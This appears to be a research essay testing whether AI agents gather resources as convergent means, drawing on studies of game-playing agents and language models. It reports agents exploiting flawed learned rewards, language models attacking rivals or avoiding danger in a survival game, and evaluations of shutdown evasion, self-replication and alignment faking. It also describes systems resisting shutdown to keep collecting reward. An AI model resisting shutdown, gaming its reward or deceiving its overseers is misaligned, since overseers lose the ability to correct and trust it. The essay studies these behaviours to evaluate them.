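Thorstad accepts that a simple agent may come to value keys for their own sake, but doubts that more capable systems will. As systems meet a wider range of situations, Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer and less varied, as they do in people. Thorstad therefore thinks a language model trained on text from nearly all areas of human knowledge is unlikely to hoard keys. To support this, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would collect keys without opening chests. It replied that this would be "an inefficient and suboptimal strategy" because the game rewards opened chests.

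The shield experiment supports Thorstad's point about variety. So does CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels. A third game, in which the agent was trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, fits less well. When Langosco and colleagues instead let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. A little variety is sometimes enough, but designers have to guess which kind they need.

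GPT-4o's answer is weaker evidence because it shows only that the model can name the right strategy when someone describes the game, whereas the maze agent's mistake was in how it acted. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that learned before the pandemic to book restaurants for Alice and her friends. Later it knows that she prefers video calls, but it books restaurants anyway. The example is hypothetical, but it shows how a system could know what someone wants and still not act on it.

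Shah and colleagues also tested a language model, Gopher, on expressions such as x + y − 3. It had to ask the user for the unknown numbers before working out the answer. The prompt contained ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when there were no unknowns, as in 6 + 2, it still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?", even though the questions were only a means of getting missing information.

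This is a small counterexample to the idea that broad training prevents the error. Gopher had learned from a great deal of text, and its prompt included an instruction to give the answer once it knew all the values. But Gopher is several generations old, and the ten examples made the mistake easy to make. The result shows that a language model can make the error, but it gives little evidence of how often a current one would.

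In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, the failure was unintended. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, and it learned to follow another player that did, although following earned no reward directly. When researchers replaced this guide with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed and did far worse than an agent acting at random, even though it could observe its negative rewards. Many of the other examples were built deliberately, and Shah and colleagues say that these give little information about how likely the problem is in practice.

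Thorstad adds that no known case comes close to the degree of error a catastrophe would require. That fairly describes these experiments, in which, at worst, an agent fails to open a chest or eat an apple.

### When the reward pays for value

The keys-and-chests agent trained on a correct reward, but *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies rewards that already confuse means with ends. In its opening example, Alice's AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If the assistant wrongly concludes that she enjoys them, it will cook more vegetables when it should be looking for a healthier ice cream.

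Designers often have a program learn the reward from choices like Alice's. In a common method, people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the program looks for a reward function that tends to give the preferred clips higher total reward. But people also consider where a clip leads, and the method ignores this.

In a simple case, each clip shows a single move, and both clips in a pair start in the same state s. One move leads to state a and the other to state b. A person who looks ahead compares r(s) + V(a) with r(s) + V(b), where r is the reward and V the value. The r(s) cancels, so the choice depends only on V(a) − V(b), but the program assumes that it depends on a difference in reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states, the program learns a reward equal to the value plus a constant. With longer clips, it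 learns a mixture of reward and value.

They describe the mixture with a number β between 0 and 1:

learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

Adding a constant to the reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best. When β is 0, the learned reward is correct, and when β is 1, it is pure value.

Their main example is a world with three states, in which the agent can choose to move or stay:

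- The common state pays 0. If the agent tries to move, it reaches the middle state with a small probability ε and otherwise remains where it is.
- The middle state pays −1. Moving always leads to the goal, and staying keeps the agent in the middle.
- The goal pays a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state.

The designers want the highest average reward per step. If M is 20 and ε is 0.01, the agent waits an average of about 100 steps in the common state. A full cycle then takes about 102 steps and earns −1 + 20 = 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the highest average the agent can achieve.

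Now suppose the learned reward is M/20, or 1, in the middle state instead of −1, and is correct everywhere else. Going round the cycle earns 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step. Staying in the middle earns 1 per step, nearly five times as much. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible in this world.

With these numbers, any reward above about 0.2 for the middle state makes staying the better choice, so the reward doesn't have to be as high as 1. The next table shows how a mixture of reward and value reaches that threshold. Value here counts only reward above the long-run average, which keeps the total finite, and each figure is relative to the common state.

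| State | True reward | Value | 90% reward, 10% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | −1 | 18.6 | 0.96 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.8 | 19.98 |

The middle state is almost as valuable as the goal because it is one step away, so even a little value in the mixture outweighs the −1. Here a β of just over 0.06 is enough to make the agent stay. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that in their three-state world, however small the share of value in the learned reward, the best policy under that reward earns −1 per step if M is large enough and ε small enough.

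They identify two features that make a world sensitive to this mistake: high-reward states are hard to revisit, and the agent can stay indefinitely in some states with high value but low reward. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and they think their exact definition of the mixture is probably too strict to hold in real settings.

The mistake also depends on rewarding value at every step, which potential-based shaping avoids. Marklund and colleagues mention another reward that is safe in theory, which measures how good an action is compared with the best one available. But they report that agents did poorly when Knox and colleagues tried learned approximations of this reward.

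### A ladder and a window

Marklund and colleagues find the same pattern in two Atari games from an earlier study. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine games without giving them the score. A program learned the reward from comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. Normally the comparisons continued during training, so the program kept correcting the reward. In a separate experiment, Ibarz and colleagues froze the learned reward from a successful run and trained a new agent on it.

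In three games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than those trained normally. They found flaws in the frozen reward, and their predicted reward rose sharply as their actual score fell.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* breaks the route to the first key into five parts: down a ladder, down a rope, down a second ladder, over a skull and up a third ladder. If a player completed each part half the time, the chance of getting the key would be 1 in 32 at the start and 1 in 2 at the foot of the third ladder. The value of the player's position keeps rising as the player climbs, but the game gives no reward until the player has the key. A learned reward based on the value of a position will therefore be high near the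 top of the ladder, and an agent can collect it indefinitely by standing on a rung.

In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping to catch the suspect. Each pass gave it learned reward but no points. Sometimes the agent jumped and missed. Marklund and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent also got learned reward for almost catching the suspect, which they treat as a separate problem.

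Human foresight may not be the cause in these two cases, however. In most of the experiments, a program compared the clips and preferred whichever scored more points, without looking ahead. The frozen rewards probably came from such runs. Ibarz and colleagues blame poor timing instead. A clip of the agent getting a key also includes the moments before it, and the comparison doesn't show which moment earned the points. Some of the reward can therefore end up on the ladder, giving the agent the same incentive that human foresight would.

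The runs with human judges better support Marklund and colleagues' explanation. In Pong and Breakout, people cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. Hitting the ball is a means of scoring, but once the learned reward favoured it, an agent could sometimes gain reward by letting the ball past and getting an easy hit after the restart. People also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. According to Ibarz and colleagues, this feedback created "reward pits" that trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour.

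They saw lasting exploitation only when the learned reward was frozen. While comparisons continue, the judge can rate a clip of an agent standing on a ladder as worse than one in which it makes progress, which changes the learned reward.

### Habit and strategy

The ladder started as a means and became the equivalent of the coin in the toy game. Once an agent is rewarded for a means, it can repeat the same motions or stay put, and never use the means for anything. The agent on the ladder was good at earning the reward it had trained on, whereas the agent with too many keys was bad at it. Langosco and colleagues point out that this difference can be used to tell a faulty reward from goal misgeneralisation, although both agents might look equally obsessed on screen.

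Marklund and colleagues apply the distinction to shutdown. The usual argument is that an AI system resists being switched off because survival is a means to its goal. They describe a different possibility, in which people want a system to shut itself down and its learned reward function also rewards steps towards doing so. The system might then stay on to keep collecting that reward. Both systems would avoid shutdown, but only the first would do so for the reason given by the instrumental convergence thesis.

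Gathering too much can be misread in the same way. An agent that fills its inventory with keys may seem to understand how useful resources are when it has only learned to pick up keys. The habit is still relevant to the thesis, since it formed because keys were useful in training. If some item helped with many different goals, agents trained on any of those goals might learn to collect it. Habit and strategy lead to much the same behaviour until the item stops being useful.

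They also call for different remedies. More varied training stopped the agents in the monster game from collecting shields they didn't need, but it would not stop an agent from collecting shields while monsters remain, because those shields help it earn more reward.

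## Whether the gathering was paid for or copied from people

The hide-and-seek agents received no reward for touching boxes and never saw a person play, so they had to learn on their own what boxes were useful for. Many other game-playing agents known for gathering resources either received rewards for gathering them or first trained on records of people who already knew what to gather.

People disagree about whether agents rewarded directly for gathering resources are evidence of instrumental convergence. Some count only resources that an agent gathers without such a reward, so they exclude these agents. Others, who think game-playing agents already show convergent acquisition, can reply that designers reward collecting gold because gold helps players win, so an agent would have reason to collect it anyway. Whether this reply works depends on how large the reward was and on what the agents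 did when collecting and winning required different moves.

### Gold in Dota 2

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019, is a famous example. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy a building in each other's base. Players get gold, for instance by killing the creatures that fight for the other side, and spend it on items that make their heroes stronger, so the game's rules make gold a means of winning.

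Gathering gold was also part of the reward. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021), each of the five heroes received 5 for a win, and a hero received 0.006 for each unit of gold it gained. The hero kept this reward after spending or losing the gold. About 833 gold therefore gave a hero as much reward as winning the game. Some other rewards were larger than the one for winning, such as the 6 that every hero received when the team destroyed one of the enemy's barracks.

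Heroes grow much stronger during a game and collect more of everything towards the end. To stop the late game from dominating training, Berner and colleagues multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played.

| Minutes played | Reward for gaining 1,000 gold | Gold that earns as much as a win |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 833 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1,389 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 2,315 |
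| 30 | 1.3 | 3,858 |
| 45 | 0.6 | about 8,300 |

The designers also subtracted the opponents' average reward from each hero's reward. If both teams gain gold equally fast, these rewards cancel out, so a hero earns a net reward for gold only by gaining it faster than the opponents. The subtraction also gives each losing hero −5 instead of 0, which doubles the difference in reward between winning and losing. At the start of a game, that difference is worth about 1,667 gold.

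Discounting favoured gold over winning, because gold comes immediately and a win comes at the end of the game. Berner and colleagues express the discount factor γ as a horizon, the time after which a reward keeps about 37% of its weight. Over ten months of training they lengthened the horizon from 60 seconds to 840. OpenAI Five's first win against the champions took 38 minutes. With a horizon of 840 seconds, a win that far away keeps about 6% of its weight and is worth roughly 0.3, as much as 54 gold collected immediately, while with a horizon of 60 seconds it is worth almost nothing. Early in training, the agents were therefore learning to collect gold, kill enemies and destroy buildings, and the result of the game had little weight.

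The designers deliberately made gathering gold, a means of winning, part of the agents' final goal. They rewarded what "humans playing the game generally agree to be good", so people had already worked out that gold was useful. They also added a penalty of 0.6 for killing an enemy hero, to offset the large reward a kill already earned through gold and experience. Hand-written rules chose which items the heroes bought, so the agents never had to learn how to spend their gold.

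Berner and colleagues say they modelled these rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, whose guarantees "do not apply here". They don't explain why, but the rule for gold is enough to break them. Suppose a hero's potential were 0.006 for each unit of gold it holds. Ignoring discounting, potential-based shaping would add 0.6 to the reward when the hero gained 100 gold and subtract 0.6 when it spent or lost that gold. OpenAI Five's reward never subtracted the 0.6, so a hero that gained 100 gold, lost it and gained it again earned 1.2.

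Basing the potential on all the gold a hero has ever gained wouldn't preserve the guarantee for OpenAI Five. The proof requires the potential to be zero when the game ends, so a hero would have to lose the whole amount in reward at that point, and OpenAI Five's heroes didn't. The best policy for these rewards could therefore differ from the best policy for winning.

A smaller run comes closer to testing whether an agent gathers resources when it isn't rewarded for doing so. Berner and colleagues rewarded the agent only for the game's result and lengthened the horizon to an hour. It learned much more slowly but reached a TrueSkill rating of 155. On this scale, random play rates 0, a scripted opponent about 100 and the version that beat the champions 254, and a lead of 10 points corresponds to winning about 85% of games. The agent seemed weaker than usual at the start of games but had learned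 to coordinate fights near the end.

This agent got no reward for gold, so any gold it gathered was a means to something else. Comparing its income with that of an agent rewarded for gold would show how much of the second agent's gathering came from the reward. Berner and colleagues describe the first agent's rating and fights during the run, but not its income.

### Harvesting instead of winning

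Payment for gathering does the most harm when an agent can earn more from it than from winning. Researchers can study this cheaply in μRTS, a simplified strategy game in which workers harvest resources and players spend them on more workers, barracks and combat units. Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021), in *Gym-μRTS*, trained agents to play it with these rewards:

- 10 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss
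- 1 for each resource harvested, each worker produced and each valid attack
- 4 for each combat unit and 0.2 for each building

An agent earned as much reward for harvesting ten resources, or for producing two and a half combat units, as for winning. Huang and colleagues note that, as with OpenAI Five's rewards, an agent can earn more from other good behaviour than from winning. They avoided a much larger reward for winning because, anecdotally, large rewards can make learning worse.

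Even so, after about 60 hours of training on one machine, Huang and colleagues' best agent could beat every competition program they tested on a single map. It typically harvested with two workers, attacked the enemy base early with others, and only later built combat units. But the researchers trained each version four times and picked the runs that won most, so the agent they describe was also selected for winning, separately from its training reward.

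Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *Action Guidance*, had already compared a shaped reward with a win-only reward in the same game, against an opponent that acted mostly at random. Besides some smaller bonuses, the shaped reward gave 1 for harvesting a resource, 1 for bringing it back to base, 5 for a win and 7 for producing a combat unit, so a single combat unit earned more than winning.

Agents trained with the shaped reward averaged 0.08 over ten runs, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, which is barely better than drawing every game. Some learned to attack early with their workers, while others concentrated on harvesting and producing units. Huang and Ontañón illustrate one game in which an agent had workers, barracks and combat units but still hadn't won after 6,000 time steps.

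Agents rewarded only for winning did no better, averaging −0.07, because they rarely won by luck. To solve this, Huang and Ontañón trained two agents together. A helper learned from the shaped reward, and the main agent learned only from wins and losses. The main agent took the helper's actions 95% of the time at first, then gradually switched to its own.

The best version of the main agent averaged 0.52 and almost always learned to attack early with its workers. In the illustrated game, it was about to win after 440 steps. A game that short leaves little time for stockpiling, and beating such a weak opponent doesn't require much. The result is less secure than the average suggests because scores varied widely between runs. The same method scored only 0.11 without an adjustment that skipped updates from play that had earned no reward.

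A second task was to produce as many combat units as possible. Producing units used up resources, so every agent had to harvest. Agents with the shaped reward harvested everything available before producing combat units, probably because the rewards for harvesting were easier to get. One had three combat units after 1,410 steps. A main agent, rewarded only for combat units, harvested resources and produced units at the same time, as professional players do, and had three after 890 steps.

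| How the agent trained | Average result against the random opponent | Combat units produced |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only for the goal | −0.07 | 0.0 |
| Shaped reward | 0.08 | 9.6 |
| Main agent that followed the helper for longer | 0.52 | 7.0 |
| Main agent that soon acted independently | −0.05 | 9.5 |

The order in which an agent gathers and builds can help show whether it was rewarded for gathering. An agent that harvests only to build should start building as soon as it has enough resources, while one that earns reward for each resource has a reason to keep collecting first.

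The clue can be misleading, however, because the main agents that followed the helper for longer also harvested everything before producing combat units, although harvesting had never earned them any reward. They had learned this order from the helper, which was rewarded for harvesting. To establish why an agent gathers, researchers therefore need to know whose behaviour it learned from, even when its own reward came only from reaching the goal.

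The same conflict between collecting and winning arises in StarCraft II, which has a built-in score that designers can use as a reward. According to *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018), an agent trying to raise this score may pass up its best chance to attack the enemy base and win. Rewarding only wins and losses worked well against easy opponents but relatively poorly at difficulty level 7, which helps explain why designers reward resources despite knowing the risk.

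### Play copied from people

Designers have less need to reward gathering if an agent already knows how to gather. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, received a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discounting. Mining minerals earned no reward of its own, so by this measure the minerals were purely a means. But Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that AlphaStar first learned to predict human players' actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%.

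DeepMind (2019) says that this imitation taught AlphaStar the basic strategies people use for controlling units and for the larger plan of the game. Before any reinforcement learning, the agent beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95% of games. Vinyals and colleagues rate their imitation-only agents above 84% of ranked human players. They rate the final system, which trained for another 44 days against other agents, above 99.8%.

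Human play continued to shape AlphaStar during those 44 days. It received a penalty whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation-only agent. It could also earn extra reward for following the build order of a human game (the first 20 buildings and units the player made) and for matching the overall set of units, buildings and upgrades in that game. Each of these two rewards was active 25% of the time. AlphaStar therefore earned reward for resembling players who had mined minerals, though it earned none for the minerals themselves.

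Vinyals and colleagues measured how much the human data mattered in a simpler setting, with one map and less training. On their rating scale, a player that never acts scores 0. The agent with all the human data reached 1,540, and an agent that only imitated people reached 936. An agent with no human data reached 149, far below the game's "Very Easy" opponent at 418. That agent might have learned to run an economy with more training, but the experiment doesn't show that a reward for winning would have led AlphaStar to discover mining.

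Reinforcement learning could have removed AlphaStar's copied habit of mining if mining had made it lose. AlphaStar kept mining as it became much stronger, so the habit evidently suited the goal of winning. But like gathering the wood that a win requires, mining is weak evidence for instrumental convergence, because StarCraft players need resources to make units and buildings.

### Language models that play games

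Language models learn from a far wider range of human behaviour than StarCraft replays contain. People write about earning money, storing food and defending land, and they do these things for many reasons. A model that copies them may gather resources because gathering served many goals in the lives described in its training text. This would be some evidence that resources are useful for many human goals, but it wouldn't show that an agent with no human examples would learn this.

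Agents may gather resources because they copy people, but a game's score or the wording of the prompt may also encourage it. MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, is one of the better-known tests of power-seeking in games. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) explains that actions in these games carry labels for game points and achievements, and separate ones for power-seeking, ethical violations and harm to well-being.

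The power score adds up four quantities in each scene: physical energy, money, influence on others' well-being and effects on social status. It then adds up the scene totals in each playthrough and averages the results over several playthroughs.

Keeping power separate from points is a good start, because an agent trained on points isn't automatically rewarded for gaining power. But a story can award an achievement for becoming rich or gaining office, and money would then be part of the goal. The power score also doesn't measure what an agent does with its power. An agent that gains 5 units of money and never uses them scores the same as one that later spends them to reach an achievement. Before counting the money as a resource gathered as a means, researchers would have to check the achievements in each game and the later scenes where the money could help. The same caution applies to the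 social text games that Ngo and colleagues cite.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) removed the score. They placed language models in a grid world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for resources. The prompt gives the rules. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and reaching an energy source adds 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

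The prompt sets no goal, and the models don't learn from reward as they play. Their behaviour must come from their earlier training and the prompt, which mentions both dying and killing. In preliminary experiments, Masumori and Ikegami tried milder words for the attack and saw similar behaviour.

In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3% of trials. Masumori and Ikegami then added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked in half of the trials.

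These figures are consistent with six trials per model and prompt, which would mean GPT-4o went from five attacks to one. If the extra sentence had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 8% of the time. The finding is worth testing again with more trials, preferably on newer models.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct, since they became rarer once the prompt described the situation as a game. But the model may instead have continued the kind of story the prompt suggested, as starving characters in survival stories fight more often than players of a friendly simulation. Calling the situation a game changed neither the rules nor the risk of dying, so an agent that wanted energy to stay alive had the same reason to attack under both prompts. However, an agent that cared less about dying in a game would have had less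 reason to attack, so the test can't rule out a survival goal either.

In another experiment, the prompt did include a goal, which was to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. GPT-4o complied every time when the path was safe, but in 33.3% of trials when the only way to the treasure led through poison that would soon kill the agent. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time even when they had to cross the poison.

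GPT-4o's avoidance of the poison looks more like a separate preference for staying alive, or a habit of avoiding danger, than a means to its assigned goal of getting the treasure. The instrumental convergence thesis doesn't explain this behavior, because an agent that wanted only the treasure would have crossed if it could get there before dying. If it couldn't, staying alive wouldn't have helped, because there was no other route to the treasure.

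Not all the models gathered without limit. GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stopped moving once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its maximum, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. An agent's actions can also differ from what it writes. In an example from the appendix, an agent with 343 units of energy and ten sources in view wrote about "prioritizing systematic energy accumulation" and then stayed where it was.

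The hider and seeker in *AgentGarten* did have assigned goals, so their use of panels and ramps is a better example of using objects as means. However, they too may have copied this behavior from text.

### Comparing stages of training

Masumori and Ikegami attribute the survival behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. However, they tested only finished models, which had also gone through other kinds of training. The models behaved very differently, although their developers presumably trained them on a lot of similar text. This suggests that later training made a difference.

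To separate the two influences, researchers can test saved copies of one model from different stages of its training. A habit that comes from human text should appear before reinforcement learning begins, while one that reinforcement learning produces should become more common as that stage proceeds.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, made this comparison with OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released many saved copies. The model first learned from text, then learned to imitate example answers, and then to favour answers preferred over others. Finally, it learned by reinforcement on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

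The researchers gave each of 16 copies the same 76 written tasks. The tasks cover six kinds of behaviour: evading shutdown, hacking, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed the relevant behaviour.

| Stage of training | Answers judged to show the behaviour |
|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% |
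| After learning from preferred answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, final copy | 11.8% |

The share of answers showing the behaviour rose from a quarter to 38.2% before any reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning wasn't necessary for it. During reinforcement learning, the share rose further and then fell well below its starting point. For this model, at least, the results don't support the idea that reinforcement learning steadily increases such behaviour.

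The fall is probably more than chance. The earlier copy, which had only imitated example answers, showed the behaviour on 13 tasks where the final copy did not, and the reverse was true on 3 tasks. Sixteen flips of a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

The peak at step 200 is less certain. Alparslan and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge the same answers, and the two judges agreed on only 55% of them at that step, compared with 88% at the end.

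The fall might also be due to the researchers cutting answers off at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. If later copies reasoned for longer before answering, the limit could have removed more of their plans, leaving less for the judge to flag. Comparing answer lengths would help check this.

The earliest version in the comparison had already been trained on example answers, so its 25% can't all be attributed to ordinary human text. Testing the model before that training would show how much the examples added. Some prompts also invite the behaviour. In one, the model is asked how it would handle climate sceptics at a conference, including "steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice".

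The type of reward matters too. Alparslan and colleagues point out that a reward for correct mathematics or code gives a model little direct reason to acquire resources or preserve itself. A model trained to win long games in which resources help might develop differently. Their test covered six kinds of behaviour but not resource gathering, and the model only wrote answers. The agent with 343 units of energy shows that writing about a plan is different from carrying it out.

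Researchers could apply the same method to gathering by running the energy game on saved copies of one model, with many more than six trials per copy. They would also need a version of the game in which energy never runs out and agents can't spend it. A copy that still collected energy there would be following a habit, whereas one that collected it only when it was useful would be treating it as a means, although it might have learned to do so from text.

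Testing a model trained only to continue text would be harder, because it may not follow the game's instructions. Researchers could first show it a few example moves, but if the agents in those examples gathered energy, the model might copy them.

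## Whether the gathering survives a change of goal

Researchers can open the door in advance to check whether an agent pursues the key only as a means. They have to change the agent's goal to find out whether keys are also a convergent means.

### Four tests

The tests build on one another, so the order matters:

1. Make the resource useless, for instance by leaving the door open, and change nothing else.
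2. Supply more of the resource than the agent can use.
3. Give the agent a different final goal in the same game, and let it retrain or replan.
4. Repeat the third test with many goals, chosen without regard to the resource.

The first two tests show whether the agent gathers something as a means, and the last two show whether other goals call for the same means. If an agent fails the first test, its result on the third is unreliable, because it could be gathering under the new goal out of habit.

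When its reward changes, a trained network may keep behaving as it learned to under the old one, so a fair third test starts with an untrained network. A program that plans by searching through future moves can search for moves that serve the new goal without being retrained.

| Test | Item that pays reward | Convergent means | Means that suits only this goal | Habit left by training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
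| Make it useless | Gathering goes on | Stops | Stops | Goes on |
| Supply a surplus | Goes on | Stops at enough, or a little above as a reserve | The same | Goes on |
| Change the goal and start afresh | Stops unless the new reward pays for it or makes it useful | Usually returns | Stops | Doesn't form unless the item is useful again |
| Try many goals | Follows the payments | Returns for most goals | Returns for few | Follows what was useful in training |

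People who set reward loops aside expect the boat in CoastRunners to fail the first test, because it would keep hitting the targets as long as doing so earned reward. People who think training turns means into ends expect failures in the first two tests, such as when the maze agent kept collecting surplus keys.

The other two views lead to different predictions for the third test. Those who already see convergent acquisition in games expect the gathering to return under new goals. Sceptics expect it to return only where the rules make the resource useful for the new goal too. In a game built around wood and gold, those resources may often be useful for the new goal, so the fourth test needs a wide range of games as well as goals.

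### A chess engine rewarded for advancing its king

Hastings Greer, who had modified the chess engine Stockfish about eight years earlier, won the $100 prize for a surprising example of instrumental convergence. Stockfish searches continuations and scores the resulting positions. In the version Greer used, people had set the scores by hand, giving points for keeping bishops, opening lines of attack, connecting rooks and so on.

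Greer wanted to produce fake games that would make the Bongcloud look strong. In this joke opening the king walks out early, so Greer changed the scoring to reward every step the king took up the board.

The engine moved its king forward at once when its search was shallow, but when the search was deep, it mostly attacked the opponent first and advanced the king only late in the game. This annoyed Greer because it ruined the fake games.

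A shallow search finds the step forward but not the danger that follows. A deeper search can find both, and can also find that a king gets further once the opponent has fewer pieces to attack it. This is the replanning form of the third test, in which the engine had a new goal and no behavior carried over from training on the old one, and attacking was useful for the new goal too.

One participant in the discussion asked whether the old scores for bishops and lines of attack might outweigh the king's score at greater depth. Greer believed those scores were gone, but the engine still treated checkmate as infinitely good. Any continuation that reached checkmate would therefore beat any number of king steps, so an attack might have been a means to the old goal of checkmate.

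This weakness is serious, but it doesn't explain every attack. The checkmate score matters only when the search reaches a checkmate by either side. Early in a game it often reaches none, and an attack chosen then would have to help the king advance or be an arbitrary choice among equally scored moves. Anyone rerunning the engine could record, for each capture, whether the search had found a checkmate.

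Another participant suggested removing the checkmate score. The engine would still have reason to avoid checkmate until its king reached the last row, because a captured king takes no more steps. The participant also pointed out that the reward should count each row only once. Otherwise the engine could build a fortress and move its king back and forth inside it forever, which would be a reward loop. Greer agreed that removing the checkmate score was the right next step.

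The modified engine also provides some evidence against convergence. In ordinary chess, almost every piece is worth keeping. According to Greer, the modified engine no longer gave much weight to material (the pieces each side has), apart from the queen, which it seemed to preserve because a queen helps the king keep advancing.

A bishop may do little to help a king advance, or it may help only after more moves than the search covers. Programmers gave pieces fixed scores largely because a search can't follow every game to its end. Without those scores, an engine finds only the means that help within its search depth, so its failure to protect bishops is weak evidence that bishops don't help.

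### Territory in Go and pieces in chess

Older results from board games are relevant mainly to the first two tests. In Go, the player who controls more territory at the end wins, and the margin makes no difference. DeepMind trained AlphaGo with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). Territory was therefore a means to winning, and territory beyond what a win required earned no extra reward.

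AlphaGo became known for giving up points when it was ahead if that made the win safer. In 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, by half a point. Under the second test, we would expect this if points are a means to winning. But it doesn't show restraint, because when a program estimates that it will win whatever it plays, the goal of winning doesn't favor a small margin either.

In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), David Wu added a smaller reward for the score margin to his program KataGo's reward for winning, which made extra territory part of the final goal. He did this partly to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap.

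A hypothetical choice between two moves shows the difference. The first wins 95% of the time by one point and otherwise loses by one. The second wins 85% of the time by 25 points and otherwise loses by five. If only the result is rewarded, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the first move is worth 0.90 and the second 0.70. If each point of margin also adds 0.02 to a win or subtracts 0.02 from a loss, the first is worth about 0.92 and the second 1.11. (Wu's bonus levels off for large margins.) A spectator would see programs trained on either reward surround territory, and could tell which one was rewarded for it only from how they played when already ahead.

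Chess offers a graded version of the first test. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues trained DeepMind's AlphaZero from scratch on nine variants of chess, rewarding it only for the result and giving it no piece values. They then estimated how much each piece contributed to winning. In ordinary chess, with a pawn counted as 1, the estimates were about 3 for a knight, 3.3 for a bishop, 5.6 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen.

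In variants that let pawns move more freely, the other pieces were worth fewer pawns. A piece's value therefore depends on what it can do under the rules, as we would expect if pieces are means to winning. But the estimates measure how pieces relate to results, so they don't directly show why AlphaZero took or kept any particular piece. The goal also hardly changed, though one variant altered it slightly by counting stalemate as a win for the side that forced it.

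### Why more options suit most reward functions

Because no one can train an agent on every possible goal, Turner and colleagues fix the layout of a world, let the reward vary, and prove what the best policies for different rewards have in common.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. Going left takes it to L, and going right takes it to a junction, from which it can continue to R1 or R2. Once it reaches L, R1 or R2, it stays there forever. The agent aims to maximize its average reward per step, so anything it earns on the way makes no difference in the long run. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the three final states in six ways.

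| Reward at L | Reward at R1 | Reward at R2 | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |

Right is the best move in four cases and left in two, and the particular reward values don't matter. If left is the only best move, swapping the rewards of L and R1 makes right best. Each case that favors left therefore pairs with a different case that favors right, so left can't be best more often than right. The two cases in which R2 has the highest reward also favor right, and they are left over after this pairing.

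In their theorem, Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" by starting from any reward function, listing all the ways of reassigning its rewards to the states, and counting how many versions favour each action. An action tends to be optimal if, whatever the starting reward function, at least as many versions favour it as favour any other action.

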